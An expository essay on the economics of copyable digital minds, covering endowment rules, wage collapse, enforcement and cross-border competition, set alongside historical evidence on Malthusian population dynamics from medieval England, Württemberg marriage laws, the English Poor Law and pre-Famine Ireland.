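Suppose a sufficiency rule requires a creator to give each copy an endowment that pays 2 a year, but lets her sign a contract that gives her all of the copy's wages. Each copy keeps the 2 a year from its endowment. A profit-seeking creator gives up that 2 and receives the wage, so she makes copies until the wage falls to 2, which happens at 2,500 minds.

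If the contract also lets her take back any endowment income above running cost, she gives up 2, recovers 1 and still collects the wage. Copying is now profitable until the wage falls to 1, which happens at 10,000 minds, and each copy keeps only 1. This is the same result as under free copying, even though every creator has obeyed the law.

A larger endowment doesn't fix this. What matters is the protected income, the part that no creditor can take, including the creator.

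| Endowment pays | Protected income | Minds | Wage | Copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 625 | 4 | 4 |

Protecting an income takes more than a ban on certain loans. A creator who also owns the copy's hardware could charge 2 a year for a machine that costs 1. Lenders could also pressure a copy through its relatives. Hanson suggests that they might lend to a whole family at once, or refuse to lend to any mind whose family includes a deliberate defaulter. A copy might then hand over its protected income so that its relatives could keep borrowing. He notes that the law would have to allow such arrangements, so lawmakers could forbid them.

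Gifts are harder to police, because a creator could copy only minds that would gladly send her half their income every year. Banning gifts would also stop a mind from helping its friends.

### Endowments that run out

A mind can lose its endowment even without creditors. Capital of 40 earning 5 percent is meant to provide 2 a year. If the mind draws 3 a year instead, the money will run out in about 22 years.

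A lineage that wants many members could also reuse the same 40. A creator gives her whole endowment to a copy and lives on her wage, and each copy then does the same. Every new mind receives what the law requires, but only the newest still has it. This can continue until the wage is 1. To prevent it, the law would have to stop minds from giving away, selling or borrowing against their capital, while leaving them free to spend the income.

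Theft and political upheaval are further risks. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies may earn its living from valuable skills and knowledge that a single act of piracy could make available to everyone. They also warn that if wars and expropriations happened as often as in the past, but on digital timescales, living a normal human lifespan would mean surviving a great many of them. An endowment meant to last that long would need unusually stable institutions to protect it.

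### Workers outside the rule

An endowment rule covers minds whose interests matter for their own sake. It need not cover an AI system without interests, but such a system could do the same work. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to design an AI with human-level intelligence that has no interest in avoiding treatment that would exploit a human. Employers would have good reason to want one, since it would need no endowment. They would also have a reason to claim that a system has no interests when it does.

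Suppose that 2,500 digital minds live under an income floor of 2 a year, and that a machine worker without interests costs 0.5 a year to run. Firms add machines until the wage falls to 0.5, which happens at 37,500 machines. The rule has limited the number of minds, but their wage has fallen from 2 to 0.5, while the owners' income has risen from 5,000 to 20,000. Topping every mind up to 2 would cost 3,750, a quarter of the owners' gain.

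A government could instead tax each machine 1.5 a year, which would make machines as expensive as the floor and keep the wage at 2. Firms would then have no reason to use them, and the amount left each year after paying everyone's running costs would be 7,500 instead of 18,750. It would be better to allow the machines and give the minds a share of what the land earns.

Barnett's forecast that human wages could fall below human subsistence works the same way. Once AI can do every task and innovation slows, the lowest possible wage depends on the energy an AI needs instead of the food a human needs. Land may also become more valuable for computing than for farming, which would raise food prices just as wages fall.

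Wages could fall sooner if AI multiplied faster than the factories and railways it works with, though Barnett thinks AI might speed up their construction too. His odds of 1 in 3 within 20 years also allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and managers who don't trust AI with important decisions.

How far wages fall depends heavily on the fixed resource's share of output. In the base model land receives half of output, so each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by 29 percent, and four doublings take it from 2 to 0.5. In an equation like Barnett's, if land received a tenth of output and other capital grew in step with the workforce, each doubling would cut the wage by only 7 percent. The same fall would then take 20 doublings, and modest technical progress could prevent it.

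*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* identifies another way wages could stay above subsistence. If there are always enough tasks that are still too complex for machines, human wages may rise forever. Digital minds could benefit too, but only if they could do those tasks and cheaper AI couldn't.

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, supports his prediction of higher average wages with a thought experiment. If some workers withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced everything as before, they would earn their old wages. So if markets are competitive, workers as a group can't earn less by staying in the AI economy. But the argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, it has to compete with the AI economy for it. In that case, Restrepo makes the weaker claim that wages and the returns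 to land and other scarce resources would still rise in total.

His claim holds in the base model. Before the machines arrive, the minds' wages and the income from land total 10,000. Afterwards they total 21,250, but only 1,250 of that is wages, so a mind that owns no land is much worse off.

### Which endowments hold their value

Writers who expect wages to collapse don't necessarily expect people to be poor. Barnett says he isn't predicting that humans will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply while wages plummet. Their conclusion depends on people having other income, and they write for Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets such as shares, bonds, property or patents to survive, and that those without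 any might or might not receive charity.

The kind of asset a digital mind holds makes a large difference. The table shows the model's results when machine workers lower the wage from 2 to 0.5.

| What the mind has besides its wage | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 |
| A top-up to 2, promised by a creator who lives on wages | 2 | 0.5 |
| A top-up to 2, paid by a creator who owns land | 2 | 2 |
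| A fixed payment of 2 a year | 4 | 2.5 |
| Land that originally paid 2 a year | 4 | 8.5 |

Land does best because the machines that lower wages also raise rents. Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a framework by the economist Anton Korinek in which humans and machines both use up scarce resources to maintain themselves. He fears that more productive machines would take a growing share of these resources and push most humans below subsistence. Owners of these resources would earn more from them as they became scarcer.

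Computers are a less reliable endowment. A mind that owns its hardware can't lose it to a landlord, but the machine wears out, and its rental value falls as newer ones get cheaper. An endowment that pays a fixed percentage of average wages would be the worst, since it would shrink as wages fell, just when the mind needed it. A share of total output would be safer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, and that even if it doesn't, a few top entertainers might receive most labour income.

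Even a good endowment wouldn't keep minds equal. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that capital used to lose value when there was too much of it for the available workers. Full automation removes that limit, and they expect the heirs of the most patient and sophisticated investors to end up owning almost everything. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), their essay calls a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. A country that imposed the tax alone could lose its capital to others, and a country that adopted an endowment rule alone would have a similar problem.

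### A rule in only some countries

Hanson told io9 that minimum wages could disadvantage the places that adopted them. If most governments were slow and cautious about emulations, he expected the new economy to grow in the few places that moved faster, which "would soon dominate the world". He had already argued in his 1994 essay that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them. Bostrom and colleagues worry that competition could erode any law that protects digital workers, and say that avoiding the Malthusian outcome in Hanson's scenario would require global coordination.

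An endowment rule should drive away fewer employers than a minimum wage. A minimum wage makes every hour of work more expensive, whereas a mind with its own capital can afford to work for very little. Whoever creates the mind pays for the endowment, so a country with the rule would mostly lose the business of making copies.

Suppose two countries each have half the land in the base model. One sets a floor of 2 and the other allows free copying. Creators in both countries seek profit. The outcome depends on whether firms can hire minds across the border.

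| | Minds in the country with the rule | Minds in the other country | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-border work | 1,250 | 5,000 | 2 and 1 |
| Free cross-border work | 1,250 | 8,750 | 1 in both |
| Both countries adopt the rule | 2,500 in total | none outside the rule | 2 in both |

The second row assumes that the first country already had its 1,250 minds when the border opened. Their wage falls to 1, so their creators owe them 1,250 a year in top-ups. The country's landowners gain twice that much from cheaper foreign labour, so the country can afford to honour the guarantee. If each mind had an endowment that paid 2 a year, it would have 3 in total. One country can therefore protect the minds it already has, but to protect the wage it must keep out foreign labour, which is hard when the work arrives over a network and nobody can tell what kind of mind did it.

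A larger danger is that the country with the rule falls behind. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the first will be 64 times as large after a year. Bostrom and Shulman expect unclaimed resources, especially in space, to matter much more as digital populations grow, and warn that a society with access to them could soon leave others powerless. But an endowment is invested money, so requiring one needn't slow growth as much as consuming the same amount would. The country would lose more by having fewer workers, though machine workers not covered by the rule could make up for that.

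An agreement would have to come quickly, and Bostrom and colleagues note that treaties normally take far longer than a fast transition might allow. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival governments could jointly build AI systems, which they call "treaty bots", to enforce a treaty. This would fail if one side could hide a flaw in the systems that the other couldn't find.

### Inspecting private computers

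Within a country, a rule that raises wages also makes cheating more profitable. Hanson told io9 that slavery pays little when wages are near subsistence. In the model, a hidden copy held captive earns its owner nothing at a wage of 1, 1 a year at a wage of 2, and 9 a year at the wage of 10 that an average-share rule could preserve.

A government can therefore keep the wage above running cost only by the expected cost of breaking the law. If concealment and the risk of punishment cost an offender 0.5 a year for each copy, hidden copying is profitable until the wage falls to 1.5, when there are 1,944 illegal minds alongside the 2,500 legal ones. To defend a floor of 2, the government would have to raise the expected cost of cheating to 1, and a higher floor would need harsher enforcement. Hanson warned io9 that enforcement might have to be draconian.

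Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, so they suggest something like child protective services. Minimum-wage and safety laws might also have to apply inside computers if most people lived and worked there.

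One proposal for limiting the intrusion is a digital inspector with full access to a machine, which would report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But cryptography might still hide some things from it.

The inspector would also have to look into places that are now entirely private. A digital mind's computer is its brain, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that inspectors may need to monitor thoughts, because a powerful AI could create and abuse other minds within its own. A government with such an inspector could switch it from searching for unregistered copies to searching for political dissent, and making the inspector forget innocent secrets would not prevent this.

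How much inspection is needed depends on what the rule is for. A little cheating would barely lower wages. If 25 hidden copies joined 2,500 legal minds, the wage would fall from 2 to 1.99. But those 25 might have no income and no way to ask for help. A government could protect wages by inspecting only large data centres, but to protect every mind it would have to check every machine that could run one.

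A government would also have to decide what to do with the illegal copies it found. The copies did nothing wrong by being created, so shutting them down would punish the victims. If the government endowed them at public expense, some creators would make more. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, which would remove one motive for making them. The government could also remove the profit motive by making creators pay for the endowments, if it could find them and they had the money.

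## What incomes did in human populations before industry

Endowment rules, quotas and inspectors all guard against the same process, in which high incomes lead to more minds, which then lowers incomes. Nobody can yet observe this process among digital minds, but economists have looked for it in human populations. English records show clearly that a larger population meant lower wages. The evidence that higher wages increased the population is weaker, and where this happened it took generations.

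### Technology and population density by 1500

If the Malthusian model is right, countries with better tools or richer soil should have had more people per square kilometre, but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. As a stand-in for technology, they used the time since most people in a region took up farming, reasoning that early farmers had a head start in writing, science and government. Comparing technology with population directly could have misled them, because large populations may also invent more. As a further check, they predicted when each region took up farming from the number of wild plant and animal species there that people could have domesticated.

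Across 147 countries, a farming history 1 percent longer went with a population density about 1.1 percent higher in 1500. When Ashraf and Galor used the domesticable species to predict the date, the figure rose to 2.1 percent. Income estimates exist for only 31 of these countries, so they compared both outcomes within that group:

| 1 percent more of | Population density in 1500 | Income per head in 1500 |
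|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34 percent higher | 0.16 percent higher |
| Land productivity | 0.58 percent higher | 0.04 percent higher |

The model predicts no effect on income, and neither estimated income effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. But with 31 countries, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an income effect of about 0.4 percent from a longer farming history, nearly a third of the effect on density. The income figures are the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, and they would be a poor test of the model if he had assumed that early societies were near subsistence, which he denied. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, and then to more populous ones, the estimated income effect for 1500 rose as high as 0.28 percent but remained statistically indistinguishable from zero.

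Their model also gives a formula for the income at which a population stops growing:

long-run income = cost of raising a child / share of income that parents spend on children.

The model gives each child a single parent. If a child costs 1 to raise and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, income settles at 4, where each parent can afford exactly one child and the population stays constant. Long-run income doesn't depend on technology, but it falls if children become cheaper to raise.

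### England after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 helps show how population and wages affected each other over time, which a comparison of countries in 1500 can't do. It killed a large part of the workforce for reasons that had little to do with wages. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that the Black Death alone cut England's population by 32 percent. Further plagues followed, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300.

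Real wages in England rose substantially as the population shrank, then fell as it recovered between 1450 and 1600. By 1630, both wages and population were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels.

Bouscasse and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had capped wages at their pre-plague level. They found that each 1 percent fall in population raised the wage by about 0.7 percent. The figure in the earlier model of digital minds is 0.5 percent, so wages respond less to population in the model than they did in medieval England.

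The same method separates changes in productivity from changes in population. If wages rise more than population change can explain, productivity must have grown. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

If technology wasn't improving before 1600, flat English wages in that period can't show that population growth cancelled the gains from technology. The eighteenth century is a better test because productivity was rising. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while the population grew fast. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

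### Clark's case for stagnation

Gregory Clark argued much more broadly in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that incomes before 1800 had no long-run trend in any society, so people in 1800 were no richer on average than people in 10,000 BC. According to *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, he also claimed that living standards stayed above subsistence for 100,000 years.

His main evidence is labourers' daily wages. In *Before the Dawn*, Clark and McComb (2021) find that real wages in England were above their 1800 level in about half the decades between the 1200s and the 1790s. They also find no lasting rise in wages before 1800 in Japan, the Ottoman Empire or several European countries, including Spain and Sweden.

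Other historians add up what the English economy produced and reach a different conclusion. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, estimate that output per head grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1270 to 1700, enough to double it, and by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870.

Both accounts can be right about their own data if people worked more days per year in later centuries. Broadberry and colleagues think the working year may have grown from as few as 165 days after the Black Death to over 300 at the height of the Industrial Revolution, while Clark assumed 300 days throughout.

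*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) estimates how many days a year English workers worked. It uses 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year, plus the value of their board and lodging. If workers could choose between yearly and daily employment, the two should have paid about the same over a year, so dividing yearly pay by the daily wage gives the number of days worked. The result is under 150 days in the medieval period and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. On these figures, earnings after the Black Death were high, but less so than Clark thought, and sustained growth in incomes began in the late sixteenth century.

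Clark and McComb reply that medieval labourers couldn't have afforded to work so little. Employers sometimes fed their workers and paid them less in cash, and the difference in pay shows what a day's food cost. If a carpenter got 4 pence without food and 2.5 pence with it, his food cost 1.5 pence, or 38 percent of his full wage. A man who worked 100 days a year would have had to feed himself for 3.65 days on each day's pay, so a day's food could cost at most 27 percent of a day's wage. The actual average between 1350 and 1602 was 41 percent, almost the same as in 1834.

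In 1377, Exeter had 28 sellers of meat and fish and 13 bakers, a ratio of about two to one. In 1850 the ratio was about three to two, which suggests that the town's medieval residents ate more meat than those of 1850. Medieval skeletons support this, and show that people were as tall then as in 1800.

The food evidence is hard to reconcile with a working year of 100 days. Even at 165 days, food would have taken about 90 percent of a labourer's pay, leaving almost nothing for a family without land or other earnings. But employers may have fed workers better than the workers fed themselves. And even if labourers worked 200 or 250 days a year, Clark's assumption of 300 would still overstate medieval incomes.

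The dispute extends to farming. Clark, in *Growth or stagnation?*, argues that Broadberry and colleagues greatly overstate the growth of farm output, and he tests their figures partly by checking whether they imply enough harvest work for everyone in 1300. Broadberry and colleagues answer that Clark's own figures would require at least 18 million acres of arable land in 1290, more than the 13.8 million England had in 1871. Clark, Cummins and Smith, in *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth*, have since estimated from probate records that only 60 percent of workers were in farming in 1560–79. They take this as evidence of high early incomes, since a poor country needs most of its people on the land to feed itself.

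Clark's claim that incomes had no trend is therefore doubtful for England, which has unusually good records, and nobody can measure incomes in 10,000 BC well enough to settle the rest of the claim. But his critics' figures are still consistent with much of Malthus's account. Broadberry and colleagues find that farm output and population both grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1270 and 1870, so farm output per head didn't rise over those six centuries. *Review of periodical literature for 2021* (2022) summarises Jack Goldstone's argument that no region sustained growth in both population and output per head before the late 1700s. Broadberry disagrees about England and the Netherlands.

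### How slowly wages brought people back

The Malthusian model also requires population to grow faster when incomes rise. Ashraf and Galor cite studies of England and Sweden in which higher incomes raised births and lowered deaths. The size of the response is harder to establish, and estimates of it depend partly on how the dispute about working days is resolved.

Bouscasse and colleagues' population figures for the years after 1540 build on E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield's 1981 work. Assuming the working year never changed, they find that the 161 percent rise in real wages between 1270 and 1440 added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth, and the margin of error includes no response. When they use Humphries and Weisdorf's figures for days worked instead, the response is clearer but still small, with a doubling of income adding about 6 percentage points a decade.

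The half-life of this adjustment is the time a population takes to recover half its losses from a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it at 354 years if the length of the working year is fixed and 116 years if it changes. The second figure means that about 6 percent of the remaining gap closes each decade. They report two earlier estimates for England, 107 years from Lee and Anderson and 431 from Crafts and Mills. They also cite Chaney and Hornbeck, who show that population adjusted very slowly in Valencia after the 1609 expulsion of the Moriscos, Muslims who had converted to Christianity.

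England's population recovered slowly partly because further epidemics held it down until about 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues account for these epidemics separately and still find that population responded only weakly to income. They suggest that modest changes in income may not have affected births and deaths much, or that better-off parents spent the extra money on each child instead of having more children.

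Such a weak response makes the Malthusian model less gloomy than it sounds. Clark thought that Adam Smith's advice on sound government was largely pointless in 1776, because population growth would cancel any gain. Caplan objects in *A Farewell to Alms: Overview of My Critique* that this "may take generations", and that people are better off in the meantime.

### Why people lived above bare survival

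English wages stayed far above bare survival even in 1650, because the income at which births equal deaths depends on everything else that affects births and deaths. Bouscasse and colleagues list hygiene, marriage, contraception and violence as factors.

An invented example shows how disease and late marriage raise the income at which a population holds steady. Let y be income as a multiple of what bare survival requires, and suppose that each year there are 28 + 2y births and 40 − 2y deaths per 1,000 people. Births equal deaths when y is 3. If a new disease kills 4 more people per 1,000 each year, births equal deaths when y is 4. The same happens if people marry later and have 4 fewer births per 1,000 each year.

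Income is the same in both cases, but people live longer with late marriage. With the disease there are 36 births and 36 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which in a stable population means an average life of about 28 years. With late marriage there are 32 of each, and the average life is about 31 years. Like the disease, war can make the survivors richer by leaving more land for each of them.

Steady technical progress raises incomes too, if population is slow to catch up. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, the wage settles where population growth cancels the effect of rising productivity:

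log of long-run wage = μ/(αγ) + a constant.

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α measures how important land is in production, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their estimates for pre-industrial England, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade doubles the long-run wage and 6 percent quadruples it. They think this could explain long periods of prosperity in ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age, which historians have often used as evidence against Malthus.

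The long-run wage depends as much on the importance of land in production as on how population responds to income. Coal and steam power let England produce energy without using land to grow fuel or animal feed, and α fell from about 0.5 to less than 0.3 by 1860. In the version of the model with changing working days, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would then have raised the long-run wage nineteenfold, even if families had kept responding to income as before. Falling birth rates have also raised modern incomes.

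### What carries over to digital minds

Population growth should also lower wages among digital minds wherever they depend on resources that can't expand. Medieval England is a reasonable guide to what happens when the number of workers grows while the amount of land stays fixed. But the history of coal shows that land's share of output, which determines how far wages fall, can change a great deal.

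Human populations responded slowly to wages because children took years to raise. A child born in 1400 needed food and care, at the parents' expense, long before doing a full day's work, whereas a copied mind can work immediately and pay for its own hardware. Parents with more money could also give each child a better start instead of having more children. A copy already has its original's skills, so there is less reason to invest in each one instead of making more.

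Average behavior also matters less among digital minds, because a few that are willing to be copied can fill a whole trade with their copies. Even the medieval couples who most wanted children could raise only so many, so population growth depended on what most families did.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of digital minds responded to income 100 times as strongly as English families did in the 116-year estimate. Under the formula, their number would grow by a little over 80 percent a year when the wage was twice its balancing level, far slower than the monthly doubling that Hanson imagines.

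| | English families | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to close half the gap after a shock | 116 years | about 14 months |
| Effect of 6 percent productivity growth a decade on the long-run wage | four times as high | 1.4 percent higher |
| Productivity growth needed to keep the wage at twice its balancing level | about 0.3 percent a year | about 35 percent a year |

The weak response in England is therefore poor evidence of how strongly copying would respond. That depends on how fast factories can build hardware, whether enough minds agree to be copied, and what the law allows.

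After the Black Death, English labourers benefited because employers competed for the survivors, who didn't have to rent their own bodies. Even a temporary shortage of digital minds might not help them in the same way. If a disaster destroyed half of all digital minds along with their hardware, wages would rise, but minds that rented their machines could lose most of the increase to higher rents. If the hardware survived, its owners could restore the lost minds from backups, and the shortage would soon end.

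English workers could also raise their yearly income by working more days. A digital mind that already works whenever it is running has no extra days to work.

Disease, war and late marriage all kept human incomes above bare survival. Digital minds would not catch plague, and those lost when a war destroyed data centres could often be replaced quickly. Their incomes would stay up for long only if a custom or law, much like late marriage, stopped creators from making every copy that could earn enough to cover its running costs.

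## Human laws and customs that tied reproduction to means

Before the twentieth century, several European societies had customs or laws that discouraged people from having children they couldn't support. Others helped pay for such children. Each affected what a couple needed before having children or who paid for the children afterwards, though nobody meant them as endowment rules. Parish registers and censuses give some evidence of how parents responded.

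### Waiting for a household

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal pointed out that western Europeans had historically married late and that many had never married. Guinnane and Ogilvie (2013), in *A Two-Tiered Demographic System*, cite a compilation of more than a hundred local studies from the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Women in these places first married at about 25 on average, and few places had an average below 24. About one adult in ten never married. In the Chinese community of Liaodong, by contrast, virtually every woman married.

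Most historians explain the pattern by a custom that couples should not marry until they could set up their own household and support themselves. A couple might wait for a farm, a trade or enough savings. This custom is close to a sufficiency rule, because a separate household cost more than food for two people. Like Ricardo's natural price of labour, the amount a couple needed depended on what people thought a household required.

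Late marriage reduced births because few women had children outside marriage and few couples limited births within it. Suppose a married woman has a child every two and a half years until she is 40. She will have 8.8 children on average if she marries at 18, but only 6 if she marries at 25. If one woman in ten never marries and the rest marry at 25, the average for all women is 5.4, nearly 40 percent lower than if every woman married at 18.

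Whether the custom made people richer is less clear. Dennison and Ogilvie (2014), in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, analysed 4,705 observations of marriage and households from 39 European countries. They found that the most extreme versions of the pattern were associated with economic stagnation, and found no evidence that the pattern helped economies by adjusting population to economic trends. A stagnant economy may itself make couples wait longer to marry. The custom could also have kept incomes higher than they would otherwise have been, even if it did not make them grow.

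A woman who married at 25 instead of 18 permanently lost seven fertile years. Spending seven years saving for an endowment would delay a digital mind's copying without reducing its ability to copy itself later. If it had saved enough for ten endowments, it could make ten copies in a day.

The custom could also survive some early marriages. In the example, a woman who married early would have about 60 percent more children than the average woman under the custom, a difference that would take generations to change a village much. A digital lineage could outgrow its more cautious neighbours far sooner.

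### Permission to marry

In much of central Europe, the custom had the force of law. A couple in Württemberg, in south-west Germany, needed permission from the local authorities to marry, and had to satisfy the community council that they could support themselves. Inheriting land or being a master in a guild was enough. The state formalised these rules after 1800, began to relax them in 1862 and abolished them in 1870. Parts of Austria had similar laws, and Tyrol kept its own until 1921.

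Historians have disagreed about whether local authorities could enforce such laws. Guinnane and Ogilvie tested this by reconstructing families in three Württemberg villages from registers that run from 1558 to 1914. Nearly annual church counts of the inhabitants let them calculate true birth, marriage and death rates, which most studies of this kind can't do. When the law was abolished, the number of marriages rose immediately and births outside marriage fell sharply, which suggests that the authorities had been enforcing it.

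Three villages are a small sample, and other things changed at about the same time. Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864, and the railway reached two of the villages in the 1870s. Either could have helped couples afford a household. But births outside marriage fell simultaneously, which suggests that the law would have kept many of the new husbands and wives single.

John Knodel's *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967) used census data from around the time when German states repealed their laws restricting marriage to show how far those laws had held marriage down. Births outside marriage declined as the laws disappeared, so Knodel concluded that the laws had limited reproduction far less than they had limited marriage.

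In the three villages, the law allowed only some people to marry. Many of the men without permission left. Women were more likely to stay, and some had children outside marriage. Those children were about twice as likely to be stillborn as the children of married women, and more likely to die young. Many children of married couples died young too, and in some periods up to half of all children died before they were five.

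Couples who got permission to marry had many children. The council checked their means once, before the wedding, and did not check again before each birth. An endowment rule would be stricter, because the creator would have to endow every copy.

Births usually exceeded deaths by enough to show that villagers were leaving continuously. Guinnane and Ogilvie argue that the marriage rules and the shortage of legal ways to earn a living gave them reason to go.

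Guinnane and Ogilvie's earlier *Institutions and demographic responses to shocks* followed two Württemberg communities from 1646 to 1870. It found that economic shocks affected marriages especially strongly and deaths less than expected, much as Malthus would have hoped. But Württemberg stayed poorer than England and France. Its guilds and councils also restricted who could work, trade and settle, so nobody can tell from these villages whether limiting marriage raised or lowered incomes.

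### Malthus and Mill on who may have children

Malthus opposed laws like Württemberg's. In later editions of his *Essay*, he called it immoral to marry without any prospect of supporting a family, but held that society had no right to prevent or punish it. He instead proposed a law under which no child of a marriage that took place more than a year after its passage could ever claim parish relief. Couples would be free to marry but would bear the consequences themselves.

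In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that laws forbidding couples to marry unless they can show the means to support a family "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the State". He thought that whether such laws were wise depended on local circumstances and feelings.

He gave two reasons why having children is not a private matter. The first was that bringing someone into existence without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life is a crime against that person. The second was that in a country that is overpopulated or in danger of becoming so, having more than a very few children lowers wages, which wrongs everyone who lives by their labour.

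Mill's point about wages is stricter than a subsistence-only rule or a fixed floor. It would count against creating even a mind with a comfortable income, if that mind's work lowered everyone else's pay. Mill accepted that people could lose out to better competitors for a job or in an examination, but he did not think parents should be free to add competitors without limit.

His argument about the child supports checking the creator's means before the child exists. Malthus's plan has a serious weakness, since the child of a couple who ignored the warning would suffer for a decision it had no part in. Malthus accepted this as a consequence of the parents' conduct. Württemberg's law didn't avoid the problem either, because some of the people it kept from marrying had children anyway.

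### Allowances for labourers' children

England before 1834 came closest to a common pool. The poor had a legal right to subsistence, and by the early nineteenth century about 10 percent of the population received some relief (Clark and Page 2000, *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?*). Each parish ran its own system, and after 1795 many also paid an allowance to labourers with large families, usually for each child from the third or fourth onwards.

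Malthus argued that labourers had no reason to be prudent about marriage "because the parish is bound to provide for all who are born". He thought relief would therefore lead to more births, too many workers and eventually more poverty among the people it was meant to help.

Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, tested the claim about births with records from 214 parishes in south-eastern England for 1826–30. The usual allowance was 1.5 shillings a week per eligible child, or £3.9 a year, which added about 14 percent to a farm labourer's annual earnings of about £28. Payments lasted only until the older children passed an age limit of ten or twelve. Families were paid sooner and for longer in parishes where allowances began at a smaller number of children.

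Boyer compared birth rates after adjusting for labourers' incomes, population density, infant deaths, housing and some other differences between parishes. The table gives the value of the allowance for the first eligible child, assuming births two and a half years apart and an age limit of ten. The last two columns give estimates of the effect from two methods. Boyer preferred the main method because it corrects for errors in the number of recorded births.

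| Allowances began at | Value of the allowance, as a share of a year's earnings | Extra births, main estimate | Extra births, simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| three children | 63 percent | 25 percent | 13 percent |
| four children | 34 percent | 17 percent | 11 percent |
| five or more | nothing | 17 percent | 9 percent |

The last row calls for caution, because a family with children this far apart would have gained nothing from an allowance that began at the fifth child, yet births were still higher in those parishes. Boyer suggests that such parishes may have set a higher age limit, or that families may have had their children closer together, but he had no data to check either explanation. Alternatively, something else about these parishes may have raised both births and relief.

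Earlier work by the historian James Huzel had suggested the opposite. In most of the 22 parishes he studied that abolished allowances, births and marriages rose afterwards. He also compared parishes in Kent that had different relief policies, and again found no sign that allowances raised births. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought Huzel had demolished the population argument against the Poor Law.

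Boyer replied that Huzel had not allowed for wages or anything else that affects births. A parish might have abolished allowances because wages had risen, and higher wages would also have encouraged people to marry.

Boyer's comparison could have cause and effect reversed, since parishes may have adopted allowances because they already had many children. He checked for this by predicting each parish's policy from its distance from London and the share of its men who worked in farming, and found no sign of it. But the check works only if neither factor affects births except through relief policy, and farming communities might well have had larger families regardless of relief.

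The wider damage that Malthus expected is also in doubt. Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, compared parishes that gave very different amounts of relief before 1834 and found no evidence of the social costs that critics of relief alleged.

On balance, allowances probably raised births somewhat, but nothing like the runaway copying that a common pool would produce among digital minds. An English allowance added a few pounds a year to a poor family's income, and the mother still had to bear and raise the child. In the earlier example of a common pool, each new copy brought its lineage nearly 100 times what it cost to run.

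English parishes also had limits that a fund for digital minds might lack. Malthus thought a shortage of cottages was the main reason poor relief had not raised births more. Boyer's figures support this, since parishes with 10 percent more families per house had about 3 percent fewer births. The counterpart for digital minds would be a shortage of hardware, which factories could relieve by increasing production.

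Boyer estimated that child allowances reduced a farm labourer's yearly income by £1.28, perhaps because farmers paid less when the parish made up the difference. If so, a labourer with no eligible children lost income because his neighbours received relief. This part of the comparison holds up well, since a mind that never copies itself also loses income when a public stipend lets others work for less.

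Parliament cut poor relief in 1834, when children already depended on it. *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (2026) estimates that the cuts raised deaths among rural children aged one to four by 8 to 10 percent and reduced rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 percent. A government that closed a common pool after copying had begun would put the minds that depended on it at similar risk.

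### Potato plots in Ireland

Malthus thought giving poor families land would encourage population growth even more than giving them money. When the writer Arthur Young proposed giving each labourer with three children half an acre for potatoes and enough grass for a cow or two, Malthus objected that small plots had already caused misery in Ireland and France. Boyer found no effect on births from the plots that English parishes let to labourers, but those plots were typically smaller than a quarter of an acre.

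Ireland was the most famous example. An acre or two of potatoes could feed a family for most of the year, so parents could divide a small holding among several children, and each could marry on a piece of it. On the traditional account, a couple needed only a cabin and a potato plot to marry, which amounted to a subsistence-only rule. The population roughly doubled between the 1780s and 1841, when the census counted over eight million people. Potato blight arrived in 1845, and about a million people died in the Famine that followed.

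Several facts don't fit this account. Guinnane and Ogilvie report that later research found Ireland before the Famine to be within Hajnal's western European marriage pattern, although observers at the time believed that the Irish married early and almost universally. According to the censuses, population growth also slowed before the blight, from about 14 percent in the 1820s to about 5 percent in the 1830s, partly because of emigration.

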